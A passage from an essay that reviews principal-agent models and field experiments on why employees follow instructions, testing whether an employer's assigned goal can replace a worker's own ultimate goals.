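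If the firm could also measure care, it could pay the same bonus for both tasks. At 0.2 each, the manager would supply 1.2 units and again be indifferent about the split, so the firm could ask for 0.6 on each and get a value of 0.6. Tasks can also compete less directly than in this example. Holmström and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. The bonus should be smaller if teaching basic skills leaves less time for reasoning, and larger if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other.

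The best evidence they cite comes from sales work. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronics firms, many of which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The difficulty of measuring one person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own staff. The representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while the staff received fixed wages and could not. In fast food, a franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive. These findings are good evidence for the multitask model as an account of the contracts firms write, but only indirect evidence about what the salespeople and restaurant managers wanted.

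### Directable through indifference

Overall, the manager on flat pay wants to be paid and to avoid being bored or exhausted. She wanted the same things before she joined the firm, and they don't change when it tells her to spend Monday on speed and Tuesday on care. She looks very much like someone with a goal slot because she will do both willingly and with whatever skill she has. The firm can direct her this way because she has no reason to prefer any of the tasks it might give her over the others.

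This would account for much of Benito's list. If he draws a salary and finds booking beds about as tolerable as shipping books, his employer can point him at either without replacing any of his top goals. According to Holmström's lecture, firms pay fixed wages partly because a salesperson on a fixed wage is willing to divide her attention however the firm likes. She will, however, take less initiative overall than someone on commission.

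*The Nature of Man* (Jensen and Meckling, 1994) describes a "perfect agent", a person who maximises according to the principal's preferences and sets aside their own. Such a person would have a goal slot, or something close to it. They would be equally satisfied saving whales, feeding the poor or making computers, depending on the employer's instructions. Jensen and Meckling deny that people are like this, even altruistic people. Mother Teresa devoted herself to the poor of Calcutta, but they doubt that she would have agreed to work for someone who wanted to save whales.

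The manager on flat pay behaves like a perfect agent only within limits. If the firm asked for 1.5 units of effort, a perfect agent would supply them, but the manager would stop at 1 because the extra half unit would cost her 0.125 and earn her nothing. If a supplier secretly offered 0.2 for each unit of effort spent on speed, a perfect agent would refuse the money, but the manager would accept it and immediately stop putting effort into care.

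Indifference explains why the manager doesn't resist the firm's instructions, but not why she follows them, since she would be equally content not to. The models fill this gap by assuming a little of the obedience we wanted them to explain. Holmström's 1979 paper states in a footnote that an indifferent worker chooses what the employer would prefer, and Ramalingam and Rauh's *The Firm as a Socialization Device* describes this as a standard assumption.

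The assumption is modest, because a very weak motive is enough to break a tie. She might slightly prefer to please the director, or see a tiny chance that he will fire her for ignoring him. But almost any competing preference would outweigh a motive that weak. If she enjoyed logistics puzzles even slightly more than answering complaints, she would spend all her time on speed, whatever the firm asked for.

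A worker with a stronger motive to follow instructions would behave differently. Suppose the firm has asked for half a unit of effort on each task, and each unit by which she falls short on care makes her worse off by 0.3, through guilt or worry about getting caught. A bonus of 0.2 for speed is then too small to make her neglect care. She keeps care at 0.5 and raises her effort on speed to 0.7, and the value of her work rises to about 0.59. This suggests measuring how strongly people are disposed to follow an instruction by finding how large a bonus it takes to make them disobey it. The measurement would work best where nobody could detect the disobedience, since otherwise fear of punishment would look the same as a compliance motive.

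The manager is also indifferent only among the firm's own tasks. Holmström and Milgrom add her private business in a further version of the model. A worker on a high commission loses money whenever she makes personal calls in office hours, so she limits them herself and the employer doesn't need to restrict them. Someone on a fixed wage loses nothing, so the employer forbids the calls. The model therefore predicts more rules for employees whose work is hard to measure, and Holmström uses it to explain why bureaucracies have so many rules.

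Such rules are fairly weak evidence against the replacement explanation. If short delivery times were the manager's outermost goal, nobody would need to stop her from working for another firm or watching television at home, because she would regard both as a waste of time. But, as Holmström says, employers have other reasons for some of these rules.

### Fixed preferences and flexible utility

The models explain commissions, fixed wages and bans on outside work by assuming a worker who wants the same few things under each arrangement. Their success supports the assumption that preferences stay fixed but does not prove it, because a model without that assumption can produce the same behaviour.

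Ramalingam and Rauh built one. They noticed that the 1991 model simply assumes that people will do some work for nothing, and proposed an explanation. The employer sets a standard of effort, *v*, and the worker takes it to heart to some degree, *λ*. She then feels guilty when her total effort, *t*, falls short. Effort costs her *t²/2* and guilt costs her *λ(v − t)²/2*, so with flat pay she chooses

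*t = λ·v/(1 + λ)*

Suppose the standard is 2 and *λ* is 1. She supplies exactly one unit and doesn't mind how she splits it, because her guilt depends only on the total. An employer would see the same amount of work and the same readiness to take direction from her as from the manager who would have been bored doing less, even though only one of them acquired a new preference at the firm.

In Ramalingam and Rauh's model, though, the worker decides on material grounds how far to adopt the firm's standard. A person who will feel guilty about slacking finds the job more demanding, so the employer has to offer her a higher salary to get her to accept it. Her goal of doing well materially came first and determined how much of the new motive she took on, so this isn't the swap of one goal for another that the goal-slot claim requires.

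A small change to the single-task model shows how hard it is to identify motives from effort. Let the manager value each unit of output at *k*, apart from anything the firm pays her. Her effort becomes

*e = (b + k)/c*

With *c* = 1, a manager who has no bonus and a *k* of 0.5 makes an effort of 0.5, the same as one who cares only about money and has a bonus rate of 0.5. By changing the bonus rate, a researcher can measure how strongly effort responds to pay. Any effort that remains when the rate is zero could come from loyalty, pride, enjoyment of the work or a wish for approval. To separate these, the researcher has to vary something else, such as how much the firm has to gain. The replacement explanation corresponds to a *k* so large that the bonus makes no noticeable difference and the manager works until she collapses. The model can include such a worker, but economists leave her out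 because they don't think people are like that.

The model can also treat approval as a way to earn money. In his lecture, Holmström describes career-concerns models, in which employers gradually learn how good a worker is. Employees work to make a good impression because it can bring promotion, status and higher pay. He thinks these models can capture people's desire for appreciation, and notes how often employees complain that they don't know what the boss expects. This makes the compliance explanation instrumental, as the commenter on Byrnes's post had proposed.

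In *Altruism and morality*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2025) argues that this flexibility is a general weakness of explaining behaviour by utility maximisation. Nobody can observe utility, so no behaviour can show that a person isn't maximising it. If somebody chooses $4 over $5, a theorist can suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Hodgson objects that the explanation comes from whatever the theorist adds to the assumption of utility maximisation, though he doesn't conclude that the assumption is meaningless or useless.

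Jensen and Meckling's 1994 paper is open to this complaint. In their model, people care about "almost everything", including honour, peer approval and the plight of others. This is more realistic than assuming that workers want only money, but it weakens their case against the perfect agent. If we found somebody who worked equally gladly for whales and for computers, we could say that she cares a great deal about doing what her employer asks, and she would still fit their model.

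The narrower models are easier to test. If a worker cares only about pay, effort and risk, her effort should not depend on who benefits from it. If it does, a researcher can always add another term to the worker's utility function, but must then give up the claim that the worker pursues the goal only for what it brings her.

A firm can also test the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In the formula *e = (b + k)/c*, *k* is the same whatever the bonus. Suppose the manager makes an effort of 0.5 with no bonus, and the firm introduces one of 0.2. With *k* fixed, her effort should rise to 0.7. But she may take the bonus as a sign that the firm doesn't trust her, and care less about the work from then on. If *k* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, her effort would drop to 0.4. Economists call this motivation crowding, and a firm could look for it by offering the bonus to randomly chosen employees and comparing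 them with the rest.

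## Models in which employees accept authority or identify with the firm

In Holmström's models, an employee on flat pay follows instructions because she has no reason not to. Other theorists thought that her willingness to take orders needed its own explanation. Chester Barnard, a telephone-company president, offered an early one in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. People refuse some orders outright and hesitate over others, but they carry out a great many without consciously questioning them. Barnard said these orders fall within a "zone of indifference". For example, a soldier who joins an army that regularly moves its men expects to be moved and doesn't much mind where he is sent. The zone is much wider for people who gain a lot from belonging to the organisation than for those who barely find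 the job worth having.

### Selling the right to choose

Herbert Simon renamed this range the zone of acceptance and modeled it mathematically. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compared two contracts. In a sales contract, the worker promises one specific action at an agreed price. In an employment contract, she accepts a wage and lets the boss choose her action later from an agreed set.

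The model is slightly simpler if the firm and the worker both value everything in money. An action *x* is then worth *F(x)* to the firm, and its unpleasantness is equivalent to the worker losing *c(x)*. If the wage is *w*, the firm gains *F(x) − w* and the worker gains *w − c(x)*, for a total of *F(x) − c(x)*.

If a firm and a worker knew in advance which action would be best, they could write it into a sales contract. Suppose instead that a mail-order firm is hiring someone for next Monday, when there is an even chance that a large order will arrive. Answering complaints will be worth 10 to the firm either way. Packing parcels will be worth 16 if the order arrives and nothing if it doesn't. Answering complaints costs the worker 4, and packing costs her 6.

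The better sales contract is for answering complaints, which gives a joint gain of 6. Under an employment contract, the firm can wait to see whether the order arrives. If it does, the worker packs and the joint gain is 10; if not, she answers complaints and the joint gain is 6. The average is 8, so both sides can do better than under the sales contract. For example, at a sales price of 5 the worker gains 1 and the firm gains 5, but at an employment wage of 7 they gain 2 and 6 on average.

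More generally, let *a* be the action they would name in a sales contract and *b* the alternative. Both sides can gain from an employment contract if

*[F(b) − F(a)] − [c(b) − c(a)]*

is positive on average in the cases where the firm would choose *b*. If the worker doesn't mind which task she does, the second bracket is zero and the employment contract can't do worse.

The same condition explains why the zone has limits. Once the wage is fixed, the firm has no immediate reason to consider what a task costs the worker. If packing cost her 12, the firm would still have her pack whenever the large order arrived, because 16 is more than 10. The average joint gain would then be 5, less than the sales contract offers, so the firm and the worker should leave packing out of the set. In *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか*, a Japanese review of the model, 鵜野 (Uno, 2020) adds that a worker who trusted the firm to consider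 her costs would accept a lower wage, so the firm can gain by building that trust.

The worker's outermost goal doesn't change in this model. She wants high wages and tolerable work, and she sells some control over what she does at work to get them. Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, treats this as an ordinary contract plus a call option, which is a right to buy something later on terms set now. Chaserant argues that this differs from the subordination that lawyers in Continental Europe mean by employment. Selling the option doesn't change the worker's motive, just as someone who sells an option on a house doesn't take on the buyer's plans for it.

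The model also leaves out hidden effort. The boss chooses what the employee does, including how long, how hard and how well she works, and the model assumes that she complies. It explains why she agrees to take direction, but not why she works carefully when nobody can see.

### Why obedience is not enough

Forty years later, Simon (1991) returned to this gap in *Organizations and Markets*. Most people who produce things don't own the firm they work for, yet they often work hard even though their managers can't observe much of what they do. Simon argued that economists could not explain this with agency, opportunism and transaction costs alone. He thought they had ignored authority, identification and coordination.

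Simon's concept of authority covers more than commands for particular movements, because an order usually names a result or a principle and leaves the employee to work out the rest. If employees did only what their orders said, the organisation would stall. For example, a delivery manager told to use the cheapest carrier would keep booking it while its drivers were on strike. Workers in a dispute sometimes follow orders this literally, which is called working to rule. According to The New York Review of Books, the agreed rules are usually so far from the realities of work that following them scrupulously slows production drastically.

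Working to rule supports the planning claim because it shows how much planning employees normally do without being asked. It also counts against the replacement explanation. If short delivery times were the manager's ultimate goal, she could not stop taking initiative the day her union asked her to. Something else she cares about, perhaps her pay or her colleagues, determines whether she plans for the firm.

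Simon explained employees' initiative in ordinary times mainly by identification. He thought it affected their attention as well as their motives, since people who work in a department see its problems every day and hear much less about other departments' problems. A warehouse manager may put the warehouse first partly because she knows so little about the complaints desk.

Even loyal employees need to coordinate. Two of them can send the same parcel twice, so they need rules and instructions to know what each other will do. Some obedience therefore requires no motive beyond wanting the joint work to succeed.

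Simon developed many of these ideas in his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which describes managers as influencing staff through formal authority, loyalty and training. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, argues that he expected members to orient their behaviour towards the organisation's objectives without showing why they would. It also argues that he paid too little attention to mixed motives and conflicts between departments. This criticism matters because people can work hard out of a loyalty that has nothing to do with their employer.

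Work in Progress' *Subversive craft workers* (2016) describes cleaners who didn't shirk, though economists would expect them to because the work was hard, badly paid and stigmatised. They also broke management rules that kept them from doing a good job. Fear of the boss can't easily explain this. Neither can loyalty to the firm, because people who take pride in cleaning well might do it just as well for a competitor.

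### Docility

Simon used docility, the readiness to learn and comply, to explain where such motives come from. *On docility* traces his use of the word to the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1932 work on learning. In a 1990 article on altruism, Simon argued that docility benefits people because nobody can discover or check more than a little of what they need to know. Someone who accepts what others teach about food, tools and manners will usually do better than someone who insists on testing everything.

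A docile person also picks up some habits that help the group but harm her. Suppose the useful lessons are worth 10 to her and the harmful habits take away 3. She would do best to keep only the useful lessons, but she can't reliably tell which ones they are. She is still 7 better off than someone who learns nothing, so docility can spread even though society, or an employer, takes a share of the benefit.

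Simon's account of docility allows for more change than the 1951 model. A docile employee can learn new ends as well as new means, and may come to feel that a late parcel is shameful even if no one complains. The benefit of 10 explains why people are docile, but she need not be thinking about it. Still, she also learns from parents, friends and earlier employers, usually over years. Simon's argument gives no reason to think that one instruction from a director could replace what she cares about most.

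### Insiders and outsiders

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, put identification into a principal-agent model. A worker belongs to a social category *c*. She is either an insider, who identifies with the firm, or an outsider, who doesn't. Her utility is

*U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c·|e\*(c) − e|*

The first two terms are standard. *y* is her income, whose logarithm makes each extra dollar worth less than the last, and *e* is her effort. *I_c* is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to the category, *e\*(c)* is the ideal effort for that category, and *t_c* measures how much it hurts to depart from that ideal. The ideal is high effort for insiders and as little as possible for outsiders.

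Suppose high effort is 0.4 and low effort is 0. The firm can't see effort, but it can see whether revenue is high, which happens 80% of the time with high effort and 40% of the time with low effort. It therefore pays more when revenue is high. A worker with no identity at stake will choose high effort if

*0.4 × ln(high pay / low pay) ≥ 0.4*

The left side is what she gains because effort makes high pay more likely, and the right side is what she loses by making that effort. High pay must be about 2.7 times low pay.

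Now let *t_c* be 0.5. An insider who slacks loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by falling short of her ideal, so the bonus has to make up only the other 0.2. An outsider who works hard loses the same 0.2 by departing from her own ideal, so the bonus has to make up 0.6.

| Worker | Ideal effort | High pay as a multiple of low pay |
|---|---|---|
| No identity at stake | None | 2.7 |
| Insider | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Outsider | 0 | 4.5 |

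If *t_c* were 1, the insider would work hard even without a bonus. *I_c* doesn't affect her effort, because she gets it whether or not she works hard, but it can make her willing to take the job for lower pay. A firm may therefore profit from spending money to turn outsiders into insiders.

Akerlof and Kranton's example of an outsider is Mike, a steelworker who hated his job and worked hard for fear of unemployment. He refused to say "Yes, sir", sometimes put a small dent in the steel, and got into tavern brawls after work. But the model can fit nearly any worker, since those who take pride in the job count as insiders and those who resent it count as outsiders. In the 1991 General Social Survey, a national survey in the United States, 78% of employees agreed that their values and their organisation's were similar. This result has a similar limitation because, as Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge,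 the firms may have changed those employees' values, or the employees may have chosen firms that already shared them.

People can also identify with their workgroup within the firm. In a Chicago machine shop that two sociologists studied decades apart, operators took pride in meeting their piece-rate targets. They also kept their earnings below 140% of base pay, because they feared management would investigate, and helped one another evade the rules. Akerlof and Kranton attribute this to loyalty to the workgroup, though they concede that self-interested workers who expected to deal with each other for years could behave the same way.

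### West Point

Akerlof and Kranton use the United States Military Academy at West Point as their main example of an organisation that tries to change what people want. On the first day, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off and put on uniforms. Each must then salute an older cadet and report in an exact form of words, repeating it until they make no mistakes. David Lipsky, a writer who followed a company of cadets for four years, described the day as surrendering "your old self in stages". Akerlof and Kranton say the Army wants graduates to think of themselves as officers above all else.

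If the training works, it changes a person's goals near the top, and possibly at the very top. But this is very different from what the goal-slot claim requires. The Army spends four years instilling one identity, and an officer can then pursue a new objective every day because following orders is part of that identity. Each objective, such as taking a particular hill, remains an instrumental goal. If an order could directly replace an officer's outermost goal, the Army wouldn't need four years of training.

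The evidence that training changes motives is suggestive at best. Akerlof and Kranton point out that pay differs less between military ranks than between levels of a corporation, as one would expect if identity replaced bonuses. But they also report a rival explanation from the economists Beth Asch and John Warner, that armies don't hire senior officers from outside and so must attract future leaders at the bottom, which raises starting pay. Many recruits are also sympathetic to military life before they arrive, and West Point punishes those who fall short.

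The training's survival doesn't prove that it works, either. Naidu's *What Simon Says* explains that Simon thought competition selects only weakly among organisations. If he was right, expensive training that doesn't work could last for generations without earning back its cost.

### Choosing how guilty to feel

Abhijit Ramalingam and Michael Rauh model an employee who feels guilty for falling short of the firm's standard, and they go further into how she acquires this motive. They divide her into two selves. A selfish inner self cares only about pay and the burden of effort, and decides how strongly to internalise the standard. An outer self then does the work and really feels the guilt. The inner self can't change the outer self's preferences quickly, so its choice is a commitment.

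The employer observes the degree of internalisation, *λ*, then sets the standard that suits it best and a salary that just covers her effort and guilt. Their formulas give these results:

| *λ* | Standard | Effort | Salary | Salary minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The inner self looks only at the last column and chooses a *λ* of 4/3. With less conscience she would earn too little, and with more she would work so hard that the higher salary wouldn't be worth it. If *λ* were infinite, she would supply 1.33 units of effort, the amount the employer would want if it could see her working, but her inner self would gain nothing from the arrangement.

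Her inner self wants the same things throughout, but her outer self has acquired a desire that can persist after it stops being useful, so whether her outermost goal changes depends on which self we mean. If she learned on Wednesday that the firm would close on Friday, she would still feel guilty about slacking on Thursday. The model thus predicts that someone who took on the motive for money will work hard even when unobserved. It also assumes that employers can recognise a real conscience, because workers who could fake one would get the higher salary without feeling guilty when they slacked.

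### Identity as one more taste

Many economists would reply that none of this requires preferences to change. A cadet may always have wanted to live up to whatever role she held, and West Point merely gave her a new one. Akerlof and Kranton's equations permit this interpretation, because the category *c* is an input to the utility function, and the function itself can stay the same before and after training. They acknowledge in a footnote that their result follows from a difference in the cost of effort, and that only the source of the difference is new.

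The category *c* is the closest thing in these models to a goal slot. But changing it leaves the income and effort terms in place, so even a devoted insider still prefers more pay and less effort.

Ramalingam and Rauh discuss the related argument that institutions affect which preferences we can see. In a perfectly competitive market, for example, generous people look selfish because no single trader can affect the price. Ramalingam and Rauh prefer the view that institutions shape the preferences themselves, and cite experiments in which reminders of money made people less helpful. This evidence is weak because later attempts to reproduce such effects have often failed.

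Like Hodgson, Simon objected that economists got their conclusions from the assumptions they added. He said they seldom checked these assumptions against real organisations. Saying that a cadet has a fixed taste for living up to her role doesn't tell us which roles she will adopt, how long she will take to adopt them, or what she will do when two roles conflict. Simon wanted researchers to find this out by studying organisations directly.

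An officer who simply wants to live up to her current role should soon take on new ideals in a civilian job, while one whose values the Army changed should keep her old ideals after she leaves. Akerlof and Kranton quote an officer named Matt, who considered civilian work after his five years of obligatory service. He said that service was what mattered to him, but the companies that interviewed him talked only about money. He may have felt that way before he applied to West Point, so a researcher would need to have asked him then to know whether the Army changed his values.

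## Field experiments on pay, monitoring and shirking

Simon wanted economists to look inside real organisations, and some have. The most useful cases here are those where an employer changed what it paid for, or how closely it checked the work, while the job stayed much the same. Neither change should affect how someone works if the assigned goal has become their outermost goal, but both should have a large effect if they are there only for the money.

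### Piece rates for windshields

In 1994 and 1995, Safelite, a large American company that replaces car windshields, gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote the chief executive as reasoning that fitting a windshield takes an hour, apart from travel. If installers worked an eight-hour day but spent only two and a half hours fitting glass, he wanted to know what they were doing the rest of the time.

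Under the new scheme, an installer received the higher of his piece-rate earnings and a guaranteed wage, which was roughly what he had earned before. Suppose the guarantee is $100 a day and the rate is $25 a windshield. An installer who fits three a day gains nothing by fitting a fourth, because he gets $100 either way, but one who can fit six without much strain now earns $150. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, therefore expected average output to rise, but unevenly. He also expected the firm to attract faster installers, since the hourly wage had not rewarded speed.

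He was right on both counts. Output per worker rose by between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant. In the version he published in 2000, which covers about 3,000 workers over 19 months, the gain was 44%.

Only part of this gain is evidence about motives, because a firm's average can also rise when quick workers arrive and stay, without anybody trying harder. Lazear followed individual installers through the change, and in the published version he attributed about half of the gain to the average worker producing more. That half is an increase of roughly a fifth from people who already had the skill and hadn't been using all of it. If fitting windshields had been their outermost goal, they would have been producing this much before anyone offered them $25.

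But this doesn't show that they worked only for money, because in the hidden-effort model a bonus raises effort by the same amount whether or not the worker also takes pride in the job. Also, the firm introduced the scheme under new management and did not choose at random who got it first, although Lazear found no sign that people worked harder just because something had changed.

Lazear thought his data "unambiguously refuted" claims by sociologists and others that paying for output may reduce it. This is fair for jobs where the employer can easily count output. But he didn't conclude that piece rates are good in general. He reasoned that firms that keep hourly wages must get something in return, perhaps higher quality.

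### Cameras in village schools

The charity Seva Mandir runs one-teacher schools in villages around Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, so a school closes when its teacher stays away. In August 2003, researchers making surprise visits found 44% of the teachers absent, although the charity regularly scolded the worst offenders and threatened to dismiss them.

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied an experiment in which the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools and used another 56 for comparison. At the start and end of each day, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class, and the camera recorded the date and time. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each day after that.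 Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Over the next 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, while those in the comparison schools were absent 42% of the time.

The cameras let the charity both monitor teachers every day and pay them by the day. A teacher who cared mainly about her employer's opinion might have responded to the monitoring alone. The pay rule makes it possible to separate the two effects. For example, a teacher who has been ill may have attended only five days by the 21st, with five working days left. She can reach ten at most, so she will get 500 rupees whether or not she attends again that month, but the camera will still record her absences. On the first of the next month, the count returns to zero and attendance can earn her money again.

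Such teachers' attendance jumped when a new month began, which should not have happened if the camera was what mattered to them. There was no such jump among teachers who had already passed ten days, whose incentives hardly changed. The charity told the researchers that it looked at a teacher's record over a year or more, so the jump probably didn't happen because teachers thought it would judge them afresh each month. Teachers with very few days also had the most reason to fear the charity's displeasure when they had the least money to gain.

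Duflo and colleagues also built a model of teachers' daily choices and fitted it to data from the camera schools. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools. So the money alone seems to explain the improvement, as the instrumental explanation predicts.

That explanation fits the teachers on flat pay less well. They came 58% of the time, although an extra day earned them nothing and the charity fired nobody during the study. Their attendance also varied widely. Almost a quarter were absent more than half the time, while others came on most days for the same 1,000 rupees.

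The model doesn't separate a teacher's reasons for coming to work. It defines the appeal of a day off as the value of her time, minus any satisfaction she gets from teaching and the scolding she risks. Only the total can be inferred from attendance, so a teacher who comes every day may love the children, or she may have no field to farm and no other work to go to.

Teachers paid for attending did not neglect their teaching, which is a risk in Holmström and Milgrom's model. When a school was open, teachers with cameras were as likely as the others to be teaching, and after a year their pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Few teachers exploited the obvious loophole of leaving after the first photograph and returning for the second. When the researchers compared surprise visits with the photographs for the same days, they found this pattern in only 4% of cases.

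The pay rule did not reward the teaching itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest that teachers taught anyway because it takes little extra effort once they have given up the day to be in the classroom, so their teaching need not be a sign of devotion.

### Fundraisers who could cheat

An experiment at a call-centre firm came closer to showing why people on the same terms behave so differently. Its employees telephoned people to ask for donations and earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they could raise their pay by recording pledges from people who had never agreed to give. To discourage this, the firm called back some of the supposed donors. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and colleagues (2002) studied what happened when the firm secretly varied how many of the false pledges it caught.

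In the usual economic model, employees are what Nagin and colleagues call "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they gain more than they lose by it. A significant fraction of the employees in the study behaved this way, making more false claims when the firm caught fewer. But a substantial proportion did not respond. Employees who thought the firm treated its staff badly were more likely to take advantage of the change.

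Two of the explanations don't fit these results well. If the instrumental explanation covered everyone, all the employees who noticed the weaker checks would have taken advantage of them. If the firm's goal had replaced everyone's outermost goal, none of them would have, because a false pledge raises no money. The results suggest that employees given the same instruction and the same pay cared about quite different things.

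The steady employees may not be loyal to the firm, though. Some may dislike lying and would refuse to invent a pledge for any employer. Others may never have learned that cheating had become safer, since the easiest way to find out was to cheat.

The link between employees' attitudes and cheating also has more than one interpretation, because the firm could vary its checks but could not randomly assign some employees to feel well treated. Bad treatment may have made people willing to cheat, or people who were willing to cheat may have found it convenient to think badly of the firm.

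A pay scheme can also turn employees against one another. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another call-centre experiment, with more than 80 workers, in which pay based on relative performance raised productivity but caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Wentworth and Lorell's considerate chef would have less reason to help his colleagues if he were competing with them for a bonus.

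### Police officers after a lost pay claim

If the way an employer treats people affects their effort, their work should change when the treatment changes and their incentives stay the same. Police pay disputes in New Jersey come close to testing this. Between 1978 and 1996, police unions and towns that could not agree on pay normally went to an arbitrator, who had to choose one side's figure. On average, the unions asked for a 7.7% raise and the towns offered 6.1%.

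Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, matched 383 of these rulings to monthly counts of the crimes that police cleared, meaning solved by an arrest. Before the rulings, clearances differed little between towns where the union later won and towns where it later lost. Afterwards, clearances rose where the union won and fell where it lost, and the gap widened by 12%. The wider gap lasted for about a year.

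Officers in towns where the union had lost also seem to have put less effort into the arrests they did make. The people they arrested were less likely to go to prison, and served shorter sentences, than people arrested on similar charges in towns where the union had won. Mas suggests that the officers were cooperating less with prosecutors.

The arbitrator had changed only the salary, which has no effect on effort in Holmström's simple model, so officers who cared only about pay and effort should have kept working as before. The size of the raise doesn't fully explain the change. When the union lost, performance fell more if the award was further below the union's demand, even after accounting for the size of the raise. The officers evidently compared what they got with what they thought they should have got.

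Perhaps the officers were being strategic and wanted to show the town the consequences of a low offer before the next contract, which was usually about two years away. Even so, they could withdraw effort only if they had been doing more than the least they could get away with.

Mas found no change in clearances for murder and rape, and concluded that officers did not appear to alter enforcement in these cases. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion, or the interpretation that officers punished their employer but kept to their own view of what matters. Police in the sample cleared about 0.18 murders a month per 100,000 residents, so a 12% gap would be about 0.02. The standard error of the estimate is 0.09, so a gap of that size could easily go undetected. The estimate for rape has the same problem.

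### Tyres made during a labour dispute

Grievances can also affect how carefully people work, which is harder for an employer to see than the number of arrests. In August 2000, Firestone and Ford announced the recall of 14.4 million tyres, some of which had come apart at speed. Many of the tyres came from a Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, where there had been a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s.

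In January 1994, the company demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between days and nights, and 30% lower pay for new employees. The union went on strike in July, and the company hired replacements. In May 1995 the strikers offered to return, but the company took them back only gradually and kept the replacements. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared these tyres with tyres from the plant's calmer years and from two other plants. Four years after production, the Decatur tyres from the dispute were at least 15 times as likely as the other plants' tyres to have led to a claim for damage or injury. After allowing for the tyres' age, the number produced and other differences between plants and years, claims were still more than four times as high as they would have been without the dispute. In Firestone's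 own tests, technicians ran tyres on a machine at increasing speeds until they burst, and the Decatur tyres from the dispute failed sooner. The machine tests rule out explanations such as hotter roads or the design of the cars.

The monthly figures don't fit the idea that the replacements' inexperience was to blame, though one retired tyre builder said the job takes two years to learn. Complaints were fairly low for tyres made early in the strike, when replacements were making many of them. They were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, before the strike, and highest for those made around the end of 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers were working beside people who had taken their jobs.

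The first of these peaks is better evidence about motives. The experienced workers were still in place and the company had not yet introduced 12-hour shifts, so neither inexperience nor longer shifts can explain it. The change was that the company was now demanding concessions.

Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths. They have no direct evidence that anyone was careless on purpose, and they acknowledge that the plant may also have become worse at catching faulty tyres before shipping them. They also warn against generalising from one firm in one unusual period, especially since the data became available only because the tyres failed.

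### How long goodwill lasts

Better treatment raised effort only briefly on an Indian tea plantation. The government raised the pluckers' basic wage, while the plantation lowered the piece rates or left them unchanged. According to *Anatomy of a Contract Change* (2014), output rose by 20% to 80% in the following month. Pluckers who responded only to the pay for each extra kilogram would have had no reason to pick more, and closer supervision explained only part of the increase. The increase disappeared over the next few months.

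From the first month alone, we might have concluded that the pluckers had begun to care about the plantation's success. Gratitude for a raise can look like identification with the employer for a while, but identification should last after the novelty of the money wears off. The police officers' response lasted longer but also faded. An employer that wanted people to adopt its goals permanently would need something with a more lasting effect than either raise had.

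### The hidden costs of control

Monitoring itself can cause resentment. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a laboratory with pairs of participants. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice open or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

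Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when she left them free to choose. Many of those who cut back said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their choice. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when one was imposed, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one. But when the minimum was low, principals who imposed it tended to do worse than those who didn't.

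Later results were less striking. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. Some people again reacted badly to control, but this usually didn't outweigh what the principal gained from it. The reaction seems real, but its size depends on who takes part.

The results from Rajasthan suggest that motivation crowding can be fairly small beside the effect of an ordinary financial incentive. A camera that records a teacher's every absence is a plainer sign of distrust than a minimum of five points, yet attendance rose at once. Four years after the programme began, attendance was still 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others. Some teachers may have resented the cameras and come for the money anyway. Duflo and colleagues measured the net effect, so their results can't show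 whether motivation crowding reduced the benefit.

### Working from home

Remote work offers another test, because an employer usually sees less of what people do at home. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, studied 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. The company let a randomly chosen half of them work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third among those with the option, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse than the others'.

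These employees were graduates, including software engineers and people in marketing and finance. They still spent three days a week in the office, and their employer could judge them by what they produced. The result counts against the idea that employees shirk whenever their manager is out of the room, but it doesn't show that these employees would work without any supervision.

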